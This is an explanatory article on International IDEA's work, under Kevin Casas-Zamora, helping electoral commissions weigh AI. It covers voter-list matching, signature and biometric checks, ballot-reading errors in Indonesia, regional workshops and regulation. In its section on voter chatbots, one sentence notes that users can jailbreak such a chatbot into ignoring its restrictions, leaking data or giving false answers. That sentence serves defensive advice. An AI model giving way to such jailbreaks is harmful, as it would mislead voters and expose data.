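# Kevin Casas-Zamora and International IDEA's work on artificial intelligence for electoral commissions

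## International IDEA, Casas-Zamora and the start of the work on AI, to early 2024

The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democracy and elections worldwide. Kevin Casas-Zamora, a political scientist and former vice president of Costa Rica, has led it since August 2019. In 2023 the organisation began a programme on digital technology and democracy, and artificial intelligence (AI) in elections soon became one of its main subjects. Staff and outside authors help the public bodies that run elections to decide whether to use AI in their own work and to prepare for its use by campaigns, hackers and people who spread false information.

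### Electoral commissions

An electoral commission is the public body that runs or oversees elections. International IDEA's formal term is electoral management body, or EMB. Most of a commission's work falls outside polling day, and International IDEA groups its tasks by the electoral cycle, the periods before, during and after voting. In the months before a vote, the commission registers voters, removes duplicate and outdated entries from the list, estimates costs, trains poll workers and explains how to vote. During voting, it checks identities and keeps the polling stations running. Afterwards, it counts the votes and handles audits and complaints. Many commissions also monitor parties' spending and advertising.

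Countries organise elections in very different ways. India has a permanent national commission that is independent of the government of the day. In Brazil a court, the Superior Electoral Court, organises the vote and also rules on disputes about it. In some other countries, a ministry and the municipalities run most of the election. In the United States, states and counties run elections, each with its own staff, budget and equipment. These differences matter for any advice about AI. Brazil's court has written binding rules on how campaigns use the technology, while an American county clerk has no power to do so and may not have a software specialist in the office.

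All these bodies have to deliver a result that the losing side accepts. Because the ballot is secret, a voter cannot check that her own vote was counted. She has to trust the officials, and so does a candidate who lost by a few hundred votes. Mistakes are also hard to undo, and a false rumour of one can do nearly as much harm. If a tax office's software misreads a file, the taxpayer can get a refund later, but a voter whom the commission has wrongly struck off the list may find out at the polling station, when it is too late to help.

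Many electoral commissions already work under strain. In *Electoral Integrity-IDEA report on 'Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections'*, a summary of a joint review with International IDEA, the Electoral Integrity Project listed politicisation of commissions' mandates and aggression towards their officials among the pressures of 2024. It also listed a radical change in the information environment, meaning the news, social media and messages from which voters learn about an election.

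### An organisation that can only advise

Fourteen governments founded International IDEA at a conference in Stockholm on 27 February 1995. Its *Statutes* allow it to carry out research, run training and give "advice, guidance and support" on the role of electoral commissions, among other institutions. It has no power to supervise an election, overrule a commission or penalise a government that ignores its advice, so commissions are free to disregard its guidance on AI. The nearest thing to a sanction applies to its own members, which must show commitment to the rule of law and human rights at home. The other members can suspend one that no longer does, by a two-thirds vote.

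International IDEA's members are governments, including those of Sweden, Germany, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Ghana. Each has one vote on the Council, which approves the yearly programme and budget. International IDEA announced that the Council voted on 3 December 2026 to admit Moldova as the thirty-sixth member. The United States was never a member but joined as an observer in 2022. In January 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to withdraw from a list of organisations that included International IDEA. By April 2026 Japan was the only observer listed on International IDEA's *Governance* page.

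Members of International IDEA owe no fixed fee. The organisation depends on voluntary contributions, most of which donors tie to particular projects. According to its *Financial Statements 2025* (2026), income in 2025 was €45.9 million, down from €50.3 million the year before. Donors had earmarked €37.7 million of this, and only €7.5 million in contributions came without an earmark. The European Commission supplied €22.7 million, about half of total income. A new subject such as AI therefore tends to grow when a donor wants to pay for it, however important the Council or the staff may consider it.

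The Council appoints the secretary-general for terms of up to five years. The secretary-general sets strategy, hires staff, represents the organisation to governments and the press, and reports to the Council on the programme. When a grant arrives after the Council has approved the year's budget, the secretary-general decides whether to add it.

Casas-Zamora studied law in Costa Rica and wrote his Oxford doctorate in political science on political finance and state subsidies for parties, according to his official biography, International IDEA's *Kevin Casas-Zamora*. He was Costa Rica's second vice president and minister of national planning from 2006 to 2007. From 2012 to 2015 he was secretary for political affairs at the Organization of American States, the regional body whose missions observe elections across the Americas. On 1 December 2023 International IDEA's member states unanimously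 gave him a second five-year term. His field is political institutions, and other people write the organisation's detailed guidance on AI.

### What counts as AI

In April 2024, International IDEA published *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management*, a guide by Prathm Juneja, with its usual disclaimer that its publications do not necessarily represent its views. The guide uses the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries (Juneja 2024). Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect the physical or the digital world. Systems differ in how far they act on their own and in whether they keep changing once in use.

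This definition is broad. Juneja counts even linear regression, a statistical technique older than the computer, when its output could influence what happens. A commission that uses a statistical model to decide where to put polling stations may therefore be using AI without calling it that. This also makes it difficult to survey commissions about their use of AI, because the answers depend on what the responding official thinks the term covers.

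On this definition, AI came to elections well before chatbots did. The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) is a consortium of American states that compares voter lists with motor vehicle and other official records. The same person may be on the voter list under a maiden name and an old address, and hold a driving licence under a married name and a new address. To match such records, ERIC's software uses machine learning, meaning its developers fit the matching rules to data instead of writing each rule by hand. State officials receive a list of people who have probably registered twice, and another of people who could register but have not.

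Matching of this kind can go badly wrong because, in a country as large as the United States, many people share a name and a date of birth, and a crude rule treats each matching pair as one person with two registrations. The usual cautionary example is Crosscheck, another American matching tool, now discontinued. Juneja cites an estimate by Goel and colleagues (2020) that it risked removing at least 300 eligible voters from the rolls for each double vote it prevented.

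Many countries also use or are testing biometric checks, in which software compares a voter's fingerprint or face with a stored record. American election offices widely use software that compares signatures, such as the one on a postal ballot with the one on file. Most of Juneja's examples of commissions using AI are American. Juneja attributes this to the country's many AI companies and to its many state and county election offices, each of which can try things out. Findings from the United States may not apply well to a country with one national commission and no civil register to match against.

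Older AI systems did one narrow job, and with the simpler ones an official could point to the formula that led from the input to the result. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind today's chatbots, do many tasks far better, but it is hard to establish why a given input produced a given output. This is a problem for an electoral commission, which may have to justify a decision to a losing candidate or a judge. Recent advances also brought generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. It is cheap, easy to use and available to anyone interested in an election, including people who want to disrupt it.

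### A commission's own AI, and everyone else's

International IDEA's work on the subject has had to deal with two problems. One is electoral commissions' own use of AI, for example to clean the voter list, forecast costs or help staff draft documents. A commission could itself cause harm this way. A model that matches voter records may be less accurate for groups whose names and addresses follow different patterns from those in the data it was built on, so more of their members could be wrongly removed from the list. But the commission controls how it uses AI, and can test a system, limit it to suggestions that an official checks, or decide not to buy it.

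The other problem for electoral commissions is other people's use of AI. Campaigns can use it to aim advertisements at narrow groups of voters. Hackers can use it to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick election staff into giving up their passwords. Others can make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A commission cannot stop these uses itself, and it often lacks legal authority over the companies that carry the material. It has to work through platforms, journalists, the police and its own public statements.

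Juneja argues that false information about elections is old, and that generative AI increases its quantity and sometimes improves its quality. Juneja also points out that public discussion had focused on AI-generated false information and had paid much less attention to how commissions might use AI themselves.

A commission that bans AI from its own offices will still face deepfakes during the campaign. The two problems also make each other worse. If a commission strikes voters off the list using software it cannot explain, anyone who wants to allege fraud can cite those removals, and generative AI makes such allegations easier to produce and spread.

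### How the work began

International IDEA's *Building electoral resilience from Africa to Latin America for the artificial-intelligence era* dates the start of this work to 2023, when the organisation launched a "digitalization and democracy workstream" against digital threats. International IDEA says it did so because AI was spreading through electoral processes faster than many institutions could understand its effects. It wrote this account after the 2025 workshops, so the explanation may reflect some hindsight. When International IDEA (2023) announced Casas-Zamora's second term in December 2023, it credited him with new programmes on climate change and digitalisation but did not mention AI.

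Early funding also suggests that AI moved to the centre of an existing programme on digital threats, probably during 2023 and early 2024. A Canadian grant titled "Digitalization and Democracy" had been running since September 2022 and brought in €172,000 by the end of 2024, according to International IDEA's *Financial Statements 2024* (2025). A much larger German grant, from July 2023, was for protecting elections in the information environment through early warning and rapid response. The digital threats programme was small, spending €564,000 in 2024, about one per cent of the organisation's total, and €1.13 million in 2025.

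The subject was urgent because dozens of countries were due to hold national elections in 2024, the first such year since chatbots and image generators had come into general use. About two billion people were expected to vote. The Electoral Integrity Project later reported disinformation narratives in at least 80 per cent of the 54 national elections that International IDEA tracked that year. That figure does not show how many of the narratives involved AI or whether they changed any votes.

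On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in the 2024 Elections. Under the voluntary accord, they undertook, among other things, to work with civil society organisations and academics around the world and to support public awareness of deceptive AI content. The accord covered the use of AI to mislead voters, but not what electoral commissions should do with AI themselves.

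In May, Microsoft and OpenAI followed the accord with a joint Societal Resilience Fund of $2 million. Microsoft (2024) named four recipients. Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American association AARP, would teach people over 50 about AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity would explain the labels and watermarks that show where a piece of media came from, and the Partnership on AI would develop its framework for synthetic media. International IDEA would train electoral commissions, civil society groups and journalists around the world. Its brief was wider than the accord's because the training would cover AI's opportunities as well as its dangers. *AI for Electoral Actors*, International IDEA's page for the project, refers to AI's "untapped potential to improve electoral processes".

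Microsoft did not announce how the four would divide the $2 million, but International IDEA's accounts show that it received €700,000 in cash from Microsoft in 2024. It booked €230,000 of this as income that year and €423,000 in 2025. Most of the remaining €47,000 went to a line for exchange differences and other adjustments. The accounts mention neither the fund nor OpenAI, but there is little doubt that this was International IDEA's share. The grant began on 1 May 2024, and its title, "Fostering public awareness and all-of-society electoral resilience to AI", repeats Microsoft's description of the project almost word for word. At the exchange rates of the time, €700,000 was roughly $750,000, more than a third of the fund.

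The grant was large for a programme of this size, equalling about two fifths of its spending in 2024 and slightly less in 2025. It also put the organisation in a delicate position, because the companies paying for the lessons sell AI products that the officials being taught might be considering. Juneja gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an example of a general tool for commission staff. The accounts cannot show whether this affected what the trainers taught. The guide, at least, came out before the grant began, and the companies' money paid for a series of workshops that opened in Kuala Lumpur in November 2024.

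## The April 2024 guide to using AI in elections, and its safeguards

Juneja wrote the guide as a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and it became the technical basis for International IDEA's work on AI. According to International IDEA's *Smart Elections* (2024), the Canadian embassy in Washington hosted the launch and Microsoft took part. A French translation, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la gestion électorale*, came out in September 2024 and a Spanish one, *La inteligencia artificial para la gestión electoral*, in October. Juneja became an expert for the training project funded by Microsoft's grant. The project's first podcast episode, International IDEA's *Scoping the Impact of AI in Electoral Processes*, lists the guide as background reading.

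For each possible use of AI, Juneja's guide describes how a system might work, what could go wrong and what might reduce the risk. It takes no position on whether commissions should use AI and gives no instructions for installing it. Many of the uses have no track record in elections. Juneja found no research on AI for forecasting election costs or auditing party finances, and drew on insurance and corporate accounting instead.

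The guide leaves the hardest decisions to the commission, which has to work out how many errors it can accept, who answers for them, whether its own law allows the system, and whether the money would be better spent on extra clerks. This approach suits an organisation whose members have very different laws. But it also means that a commission could cite the guide to support almost any decision, as long as it promised to keep people in charge.

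Besides the four uses described below, Juneja covers using AI to place polling stations and staff, and to predict turnout, campaign spending, costs and violence. The guide also covers monitoring social media, campaigns and polling-station cameras, spotting odd results, and auditing party finances. Other uses include targeting advertisements and giving staff a general chatbot.

### Cleaning the voter list

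Matching software flags pairs of registrations that probably belong to the same person. Most of the danger lies in what the commission does next.

For Crosscheck, for example, *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one policy would block 300 eligible voters for each double vote it stopped. Under that policy, which Indiana had told its registrars to follow, a state would cancel the older of two registrations in different states if they shared a first name, last name and date of birth. In Crosscheck's data for the 2012 election, Goel and colleagues found about 26,000 known duplicate registrations, and people had used fewer than ten of them to vote twice. In more than 2,500 cases, someone had voted using only the older registration. The ratio comes from comparing these two counts, since cancelling the older registrations would have blocked the apparently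 legitimate votes along with the few double ones.

The policy involved no machine learning and rested on two bad assumptions. The first was that a shared name and birthdate meant a single person, when 99.5 per cent of the votes that matched in this way came from different people. The second was that voters had abandoned their older registration. Better matching software would correct only the first mistake. Juneja's remedy addresses both because officials investigate each match, and can check other records or write to the voter before removing anyone.

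### Checking signatures, faces and fingerprints

Biometric software turns a face or fingerprint into a string of numbers and accepts the voter if it is close enough to the one stored at registration. In a 2016 survey that Juneja cites, 35 per cent of electoral commissions collected biometric data when registering voters. By 2022, at least 29 of the largest American counties were using software to check signatures on postal ballots.

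Juneja warns that the accuracy of signature matching may be as low as 74.3 per cent, which would mean about 25,700 errors in every 100,000 checks. But the figure comes from a 2015 survey in which Hussain and colleagues reviewed the handwriting collections that researchers use to test their software. It does not measure the accuracy of any election office's system, and it is a poor guide to the products on sale in 2026.

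Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many valid ballots the software would reject, which is what a commission most needs to know. It combines two kinds of error, rejecting real signatures and accepting forged ones. Suppose researchers test two products on equal numbers of real and forged signatures. Product A rejects 1.4 per cent of the real ones and accepts half of the forgeries. Product B rejects half of the real ones and accepts 1.4 per cent of the forgeries. Both are 74.3 per cent accurate. Out of 100,000 genuine postal ballots, product A would reject 1,400 and product B 50,000.

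A commission should therefore ask for both error rates, with separate figures for different groups of voters. Biometric systems seldom fail, but Juneja notes that their failures may disproportionately affect people of colour. The guide suggests offering another way to prove identity and making appeals easy, which helps only if voters learn of a rejection in time. Juneja also doubts that strict checks are worthwhile where fraud is very rare. For identity cards, scanning a barcode or chip will probably work better than AI because it involves no guesswork.

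### Answering voters' questions

A commission could offer a chatbot that explains where to vote or which documents to bring. Juneja advises building it with retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a fixed set of commission-approved documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. Muppasani and colleagues (2023) designed a chatbot for older and first-time voters that draws on commissions' lists of frequently asked questions.

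This method makes a language model less likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, but it cannot rule hallucinations out. The model still writes the sentences, and it may drop an exception or confuse two deadlines. Users can also "jailbreak" a chatbot by wording their messages so that it ignores its restrictions and leaks data or gives false answers. Even rare errors would be embarrassing because they would come from the commission itself. Juneja recommends extensive testing, security audits and models that seldom hallucinate. A more cautious commission could have the system display the approved passage instead of a generated answer.

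### Counting ballots and reading results sheets

Many countries already use scanners to count paper ballots. Optical mark recognition detects which box a voter has filled in, and optical character recognition turns printed or handwritten characters into text. Deep learning can help with unclear marks that older scanners have trouble reading. The best test result in the guide is 99.984 per cent accuracy, or about 160 errors in a million readings. Random errors would largely cancel out between candidates. Errors would matter more if the scanner kept misreading a way of marking the ballot that was common among one party's voters.

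A tool that is accurate in tests may not be accurate on polling day, as Indonesia found on 14 February 2024. Officials at polling stations photographed handwritten results sheets with their phones, and an app called Sirekap read the numbers and sent them to a public website. APSN (2024) reported that one candidate's 84 votes appeared there as 884, and another's 17 as 817. Juneja mentions the case only briefly because the dispute was still going on when the guide came out.

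Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, an expert witness for Indonesia's electoral commission, later told the Constitutional Court that the software was nominally 99 per cent accurate but reached at most 93 per cent in practice. He blamed differences in handwriting and phone cameras, as well as folded paper, according to the court's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024).

Basic precautions would have prevented some of the errors. Anindya (2024), in *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*, quoted a campaigner who said the app did not reject totals higher than the number of registered voters. One polling official had trained from a document because the app was not ready. Adhy Aman, who works on Asia and the Pacific for International IDEA, told Anindya that poor testing and training cause more failures than inaccurate technology, and that OCR is usually far more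 than 95 per cent accurate. Marsudi's estimate suggests that OCR accuracy was also a problem in Indonesia.

Counts of the affected polling stations vary widely. The commission at one point counted 2,325 polling stations with misread sheets, out of 823,236, according to VOI's *KPU Chairman Concerning Misinput In Sirekap*. Monitors from the JagaSuara movement found errors in the presidential figures for about 19,000 polling stations, of which about 16,000 were still uncorrected in early April, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS*.

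The errors did not change the result, because only the manual count has legal force. Two losing candidates still made Sirekap a central issue in their lawsuits. On 22 April the court rejected both suits, finding no evidence of fraud, but said Sirekap needed improvement and an independent audit before the commission used it again.

The Indonesian case reveals a weakness in the guide's advice to use AI to supplement the existing counting method, not replace it. Indonesia used AI this way but ran into trouble because the app's numbers were published before anyone had checked them. Marsudi advised the court that results should be verified before publication.

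International IDEA also promotes its own results system, E-Recap, which flags differences between the digital figures and the scanned sheets for officials to review. International IDEA's *Legitimising Democracy with Secure Vote Recapitulation* lists Indonesia's 2024 election as a pilot and says "We eliminate human error," a stronger claim than anything in Juneja's guide supports.

### The eight recommendations

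Juneja makes eight recommendations for commissions that want to explore AI. The reasons given here for them come mostly from other parts of the guide. International IDEA's Latin American survey of July 2026 contains ten recommendations of its own.

1. Apply three tests from data protection law: necessity (whether the commission needs this use), data minimisation (whether it collects as little data as possible) and proportionality (whether the benefit outweighs the loss of privacy). Fingerprints and camera footage are valuable to hackers, and people who feel watched may stay away from the polls.
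2. Compare AI with the way the commission already does the job, including the costs. Personalised advertisements, for example, may raise turnout no more than an ordinary campaign.
3. Keep human oversight, so that a competent official reviews the output and can overrule it before it affects a voter or a result. Software may choose a convenient site for a polling station without knowing that local people consider it unsafe.
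4. Audit security, performance and ethics continuously. Each new system gives hackers another way in, and models can repeat the biases in their training data.
5. Set strong standards of transparency, interpretability and accountability, including for vendors, the companies that sell AI or election technology to commissions. A voter whom a model has marked as ineligible may have a legal right to an explanation.
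6. Involve other public agencies, human rights groups and community groups in the design. AI often does most harm to marginalised people, and these groups may spot a problem that the commission's own staff would miss.
7. Label and watermark anything that AI has generated. Juneja gives no specific reason, but a commission that hid its own use of AI would be in a weak position to complain about other people's.
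8. Build up infrastructure, expertise and auditing practices first, even when buying a finished product. Otherwise the commission has to take the vendor's word for how well it works, which is risky when vendors are pressing it to buy.

Building expertise comes last on the list, but a commission needs it before it can do most of the other items. It is also what a small or poor commission can least afford, and Juneja does not explain how to pay for it.

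### Running both versions side by side

For a pilot, Juneja suggests running the human and automated versions of a task in parallel and comparing the outcomes. The guide presents this as one of several options, but comparison with existing methods also appears in its advice on cost forecasts and ballot counting. It is the closest thing the guide has to a general test.

The main reason for a parallel run is to find out how the software handles the commission's own forms, equipment and voters, since a vendor's accuracy figure usually comes from other people's data. The software's mistakes don't deprive anyone of a vote as long as the officials' version is the one that counts.

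Clerks would look for duplicates on the voter list as usual while the software searched separately. Officials would then investigate each case where the two disagreed, to learn which eligible voters the software would have removed and which duplicates the clerks had missed. They should also check some cases where the two agreed, since both could be wrong.

Parallel running adds work for staff who may already be overworked, and a small pilot can miss rare errors. At the highest ballot-reading accuracy in the guide, 10,000 readings would contain one or two mistakes on average, too few to reveal a pattern. Sirekap also shows why a commission should keep the software's output private until it has finished the comparison.

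### Preparing for other people's AI

Juneja expects AI used by others to affect commissions more in the short term than AI they use themselves. The guide focuses on false information about voting, such as when and where to vote or who is eligible. An earlier International IDEA study of 53 countries (Bicu 2023) found this to be among the most common kinds of election disinformation, along with attacks on the commission's impartiality.

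Large social media platforms had plenty of false posts before generative AI. Juneja therefore sees the main new threat in small community groups, which propagandists used to ignore because tailoring messages to them took too long. Commissions are also less likely to notice what circulates there. Juneja advises commissions to work with local officials and community groups, give the public a way to report false information, and correct it quickly from verified accounts. He also recommends publishing election information in machine-readable form, so that platforms and chatbots can give correct details.

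Among deepfakes, Juneja worried most about faked phone calls in the United States and Canada, and about fake videos in communities with less digital experience. Before Pakistan's 2024 election, fake videos showed politicians announcing a boycott. Juneja recommends working with communications regulators to combat automated calls and faked caller numbers.

Deepfakes also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The guide offers no specific remedy beyond spreading accurate information, and it warns against alarming people. Juneja cites evidence from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) that excessive warnings about disinformation are unlikely to make people harder to fool and may increase support for restrictions on free expression. This complicates the work of a training project whose grant was meant to foster "public awareness".

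Phishers can use generative AI to imitate a commission's letters or a senior official's voice. Juneja recommends that commissions train staff, use anti-phishing tools and multifactor authentication (which requires more than a password to log in), and demand the same of their vendors, most of which was already standard security advice.

### What has dated since April 2024

The guide describes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation made little difference to election offices because the order applied mainly to federal agencies, which do not run elections.

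In early 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court required campaigns to label AI-generated content. It also banned deepfakes and chatbots that imitate a candidate talking to voters, and required platforms to act against violations. Juneja considered the rules a rare example of AI regulation written specifically for elections. The court can issue new instructions until 5 March of each election year, and Brazil held a general election in October 2026, so the guide's summary is best read as an account of the rules for the 2024 municipal elections.

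The EU's AI Act was not yet in force when the guide came out. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its requirements, including human oversight and adequate accuracy, on those it classes as high-risk. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the category that includes systems meant to influence elections, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The ban on the most harmful practices has applied since February 2025.

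Juneja also expected many of an electoral commission's own uses of AI to count as high-risk, which now looks doubtful. In May 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They are not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects them to become a benchmark for regulators. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the election category covers only systems intended to influence how or whether people vote, and only if people see the output directly. The draft excludes ballot counting and chatbots that give neutral facts about voting. The Partnership wants the final version to exclude software for maintaining voter lists too.

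Under this reading, a program that accidentally miscounted thousands of ballots would fall outside the election category. A commission that used AI to target advertisements urging people to vote might fall within it, because the draft covers anyone's attempts to affect turnout. Unless another part of the Act applies, many of the guide's safeguards will be voluntary for commissions in the EU.

The guide's view of cyber risk is also out of date. Juneja expected AI to improve malware, but named better phishing as the main near-term danger. AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Training staff to recognise suspicious emails is still worthwhile, but it does not protect a voter database with an unpatched flaw, so commissions and their vendors also need to fix flaws quickly.

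## The workshops and what followed them, November 2024 to early 2026

The grant from Microsoft and OpenAI's fund paid for five regional workshops, each lasting two or three days, for officials from electoral commissions and civil society groups. According to International IDEA's *Member State Exchange on Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, 65 commissions took part. In its account of 2025, International IDEA mentions a meeting of nearly 200 officials from more than 70 countries. These are probably totals for the series, since each workshop covered only one region.

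The course built on Juneja's guide and covered five themes: AI literacy, ethics and human rights, the curation and moderation of online content, regulation, and electoral management. International IDEA calls them the pillars of a "democratic AI foundation". It puts electoral management last because it thinks AI can improve elections only once the other four are in place. After each workshop, programme staff wrote an article on one of the themes.

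### Five regions and five themes

The series opened in Kuala Lumpur on 18–20 November 2024 with participants from 19 countries in Asia and the Pacific. When International IDEA asked commission officials which words they associated with AI, their answers included "automatic", "futuristic", "fake" and "scary". Part of the literacy training was meant to stop people thinking of AI as one thing. A chatbot has very little in common with software that draws the boundaries of voting districts, so knowing the dangers of one is not much help in judging the other. Many commissions had already discussed using AI but felt they had to train their staff first.

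The Tirana workshop, on 3–5 December 2024, was for Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans. Participants were less optimistic than those in Kuala Lumpur and stressed the risk of disinformation, according to International IDEA's *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors*. The article on this workshop covered ethics and human rights. Civil society representatives warned that algorithms could unintentionally reinforce ethnic polarisation, according to *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?*, International IDEA staff's summary of the series.

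Bosnia and Herzegovina shows why people in the region worry about AI bias in elections. It reserves some of its highest offices for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and the 2016 case of Pilav v. Bosnia and Herzegovina established that its rules discriminate by ethnicity and place of residence. Software that applied these rules correctly would still discriminate. But International IDEA's *The ethical conundrum of electoral AI #3* acknowledges that there were no well-documented cases of AI causing bias in the region's elections, where AI had so far played a small part.

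In Johannesburg, on 7–8 April 2025, participants from mainly English-speaking African countries repeatedly discussed when AI actually solves a problem. International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* describes a case study on vendors that they also worked through. The participants concluded that a commission should first ask whether it needs the product and whether the vendor has experience with elections. It should then establish how reliable the system is, whether a person checks the output, and whether the product complies with local data protection law.

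Participants in Johannesburg also pointed out that small countries' commissions lack the staff and equipment to supervise an AI system. This is a serious problem for Juneja's approach, which relies heavily on human oversight.

More than 17 Latin American commissions attended the workshop in Panama City on 20–21 May 2025, where regulation was the main theme. International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Latin America to the world #5* advises countries to start from their existing laws on discrimination, data protection and elections, and look for gaps. The workshop also showed that commissions had unequal access to technology companies. Those in Mexico and Brazil had direct channels to platforms such as Meta and Google, while those in Panama, Bolivia and the Dominican Republic had no regular contact at the companies. Staff suggested that the region deal with the companies as a bloc.

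The last workshop, held in Dakar on 30 September and 1 October 2025, focused on content moderation and had over 40 participants, mostly from French-speaking Africa. In February 2025, a fake four-minute recording had spread on TikTok and WhatsApp, presented as a news commentary from the French broadcasters RFI and France 24. It appeared to question a report by Senegal's national audit court. Participants complained that commissions cannot see how platforms promote or suppress such material, according to International IDEA's *Lessons on AI from Francophone and Lusophone Africa to the world #6*.

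Election authorities in Senegal and Benin had also piloted AI systems to find duplicate entries on their voter lists. International IDEA presents this as a sign that technology can help produce cleaner lists, but it does not report how many duplicates the systems found or how many eligible voters they wrongly flagged. After Crosscheck, those are the first figures needed to judge such systems. The Dakar article warns that the training data behind imported systems may not reflect life in West Africa, which would be a serious flaw in software that compares names.

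### What the participants reported

International IDEA surveyed participants during the workshops. Nearly half rated their understanding of AI as low, and a third of the participating organisations said they already used it in election-related work. Fewer than one in five respondents said their organisation had an internal ethics or human rights review for new technologies. On average, respondents had little trust that other key actors would follow ethical or legal principles.

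Alberto Fernández Gibaja leads International IDEA's programme on digitalisation and democracy, though his article *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (2025) carries the usual disclaimer. He reports that vendors had already approached more than 60 per cent of the commissions in the programme with AI products. More than half expected AI to harm the information environment at their country's next election.

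The written accounts of the workshops omit the number of respondents, the wording of the questions, and whether participants answered before or after the training. The figure for understanding counts individuals, while the figure for AI use counts organisations, including civil society groups. The figure for ethics reviews counts respondents, several of whom may have come from the same organisation, so it cannot be compared directly with the figure for AI use. If the two had the same base, at least one organisation in eight would be using AI without such a review.

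The wording matters most for the figure on use, because International IDEA counts spam filters as AI in its article on Kuala Lumpur, and almost every commission with an email account uses those. The participants were also not a random sample, since commissions that send people to a course on AI may be unusually interested in it or unusually aware of how little they know.

The survey is still decent evidence that many commissions were unprepared when vendors approached them, but it cannot support an estimate for commissions worldwide or a comparison between regions. The specific uses that staff describe are more informative. Commissions in Mexico, Kenya and Malaysia had used AI for low-risk work, such as gauging opinion on social media or running chatbots that answer from a closed set of material. Commissions were more cautious about using it for forecasting and for deciding where to send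 equipment and staff.

### The case for minimum requirements

Fernández Gibaja argues that commissions and their partners need a shared framework of minimum requirements for any use of AI in elections. He starts from the mismatch between what vendors sell and what commissions need. Many commissions lack the computing power to run complex systems and the high-quality data to train them. For security reasons, they may be unable to hand over voter data or store it on a company's servers abroad. They also need far greater accuracy than most customers do, because even a small mistake about an election can damage trust in the whole process.

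Commissions should therefore use AI only for a concrete problem they already have. Fernández Gibaja points out that some of the world's most trusted elections still run on paper, and offers the rule "If it works, don't break it." The framework would help a commission decide when to use AI, and would set minimum safeguards for security, data protection and human oversight. Commissions could then compare experiences more easily and make the same demands of vendors.

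Juneja's guide leaves each commission to decide what is acceptable, and a small commission negotiating with a large company is badly placed to do so alone. A framework of this kind could strengthen its position by letting it point to requirements that dozens of other commissions had adopted. International IDEA cannot make anyone adopt them, but a commission could write them into its own contracts.

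Fernández Gibaja does not say what the minimum requirements should be. Setting them is the difficult part, because an error rate that is acceptable for a chatbot would be absurd for a vote count. Participants in Senegal also wanted rules that fit local conditions. Those in South Africa complained that commissions in their region looked to the EU's data protection law while neglecting the African Union's AI strategy. A global framework could make this worse unless it left room for regional rules.

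According to the article, most commissions could not name a clear case in which AI had decided an election, and they acknowledged that it had changed the problem of distorted information only marginally. They were more worried about forged official documents or a fake video of violence that might keep voters at home. This weakens any claim that AI has already overwhelmed elections, but it weakens the case for a framework much less, because a commission that buys a bad AI system can harm voters whether or not anyone makes a deepfake.

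### The meetings of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Casas-Zamora opened an online exchange that International IDEA held for its member states. Over 80 people took part. Representatives of the electoral commissions of South Africa, Mexico, the Netherlands and India described how they were using AI and called for risk assessments and human oversight. Fernández Gibaja presented a guidance document his programme was preparing on how commissions could use AI while protecting democratic principles. The document included examples of good practice, drew on the workshops and seems to be the practical version of the framework he had proposed eleven days earlier. International IDEA planned to refine it with its members' help but does not appear to have published it since.

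The next day, southern African commissions discussed AI at a roundtable in Mbabane, Eswatini, during the annual conference of their regional forum. The European Union paid for this work, so it did not depend on money from the technology companies. Sy Mamabolo, the head of South Africa's commission, had spoken at the online exchange and now described the commission's experience with AI. Officials from Malawi, Zambia and Kenya also spoke.

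International IDEA's *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes* (2026), which came out in August, lists dependence on outside vendors among the main risks because it could undermine a commission's independence. It recommends that commissions build their own technical skills and proposes shared services for those with fewer resources, which would partly address the concern raised in Johannesburg about small states. It also calls for a law on AI governance in every member state and common regional guidelines. It contains little about costs or which of these tasks should come first.

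Another recommendation is that commissions set up units to monitor disinformation made with AI. Such a unit could help a commission correct false voting dates quickly. But a government that controls the commission could also use the unit against the opposition, so the commission needs to be independent before it adopts the monitoring software.

West African electoral commissions and technology companies had met in Dakar a few weeks earlier. *International IDEA supports ECONEC Symposium on Harnessing AI for Electoral Integrity* (Amiha, 2025) reports that Peter Wolf, International IDEA's principal adviser on elections and digitalisation, warned the meeting about private vendors' growing role. The meeting set up regional working groups on AI, including one for Sierra Leone, Liberia, The Gambia, Benin and Nigeria.

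### Checking what parties spend

International IDEA also published a study of political finance oversight, where the existing method often works badly. In many countries, parties must report what they raise and spend, and officials have to read through the paperwork. For *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight* (2026), Sam Power and Jeong interviewed officials from nine commissions about using AI for this task. British research money funded the report, which carries the usual disclaimer.

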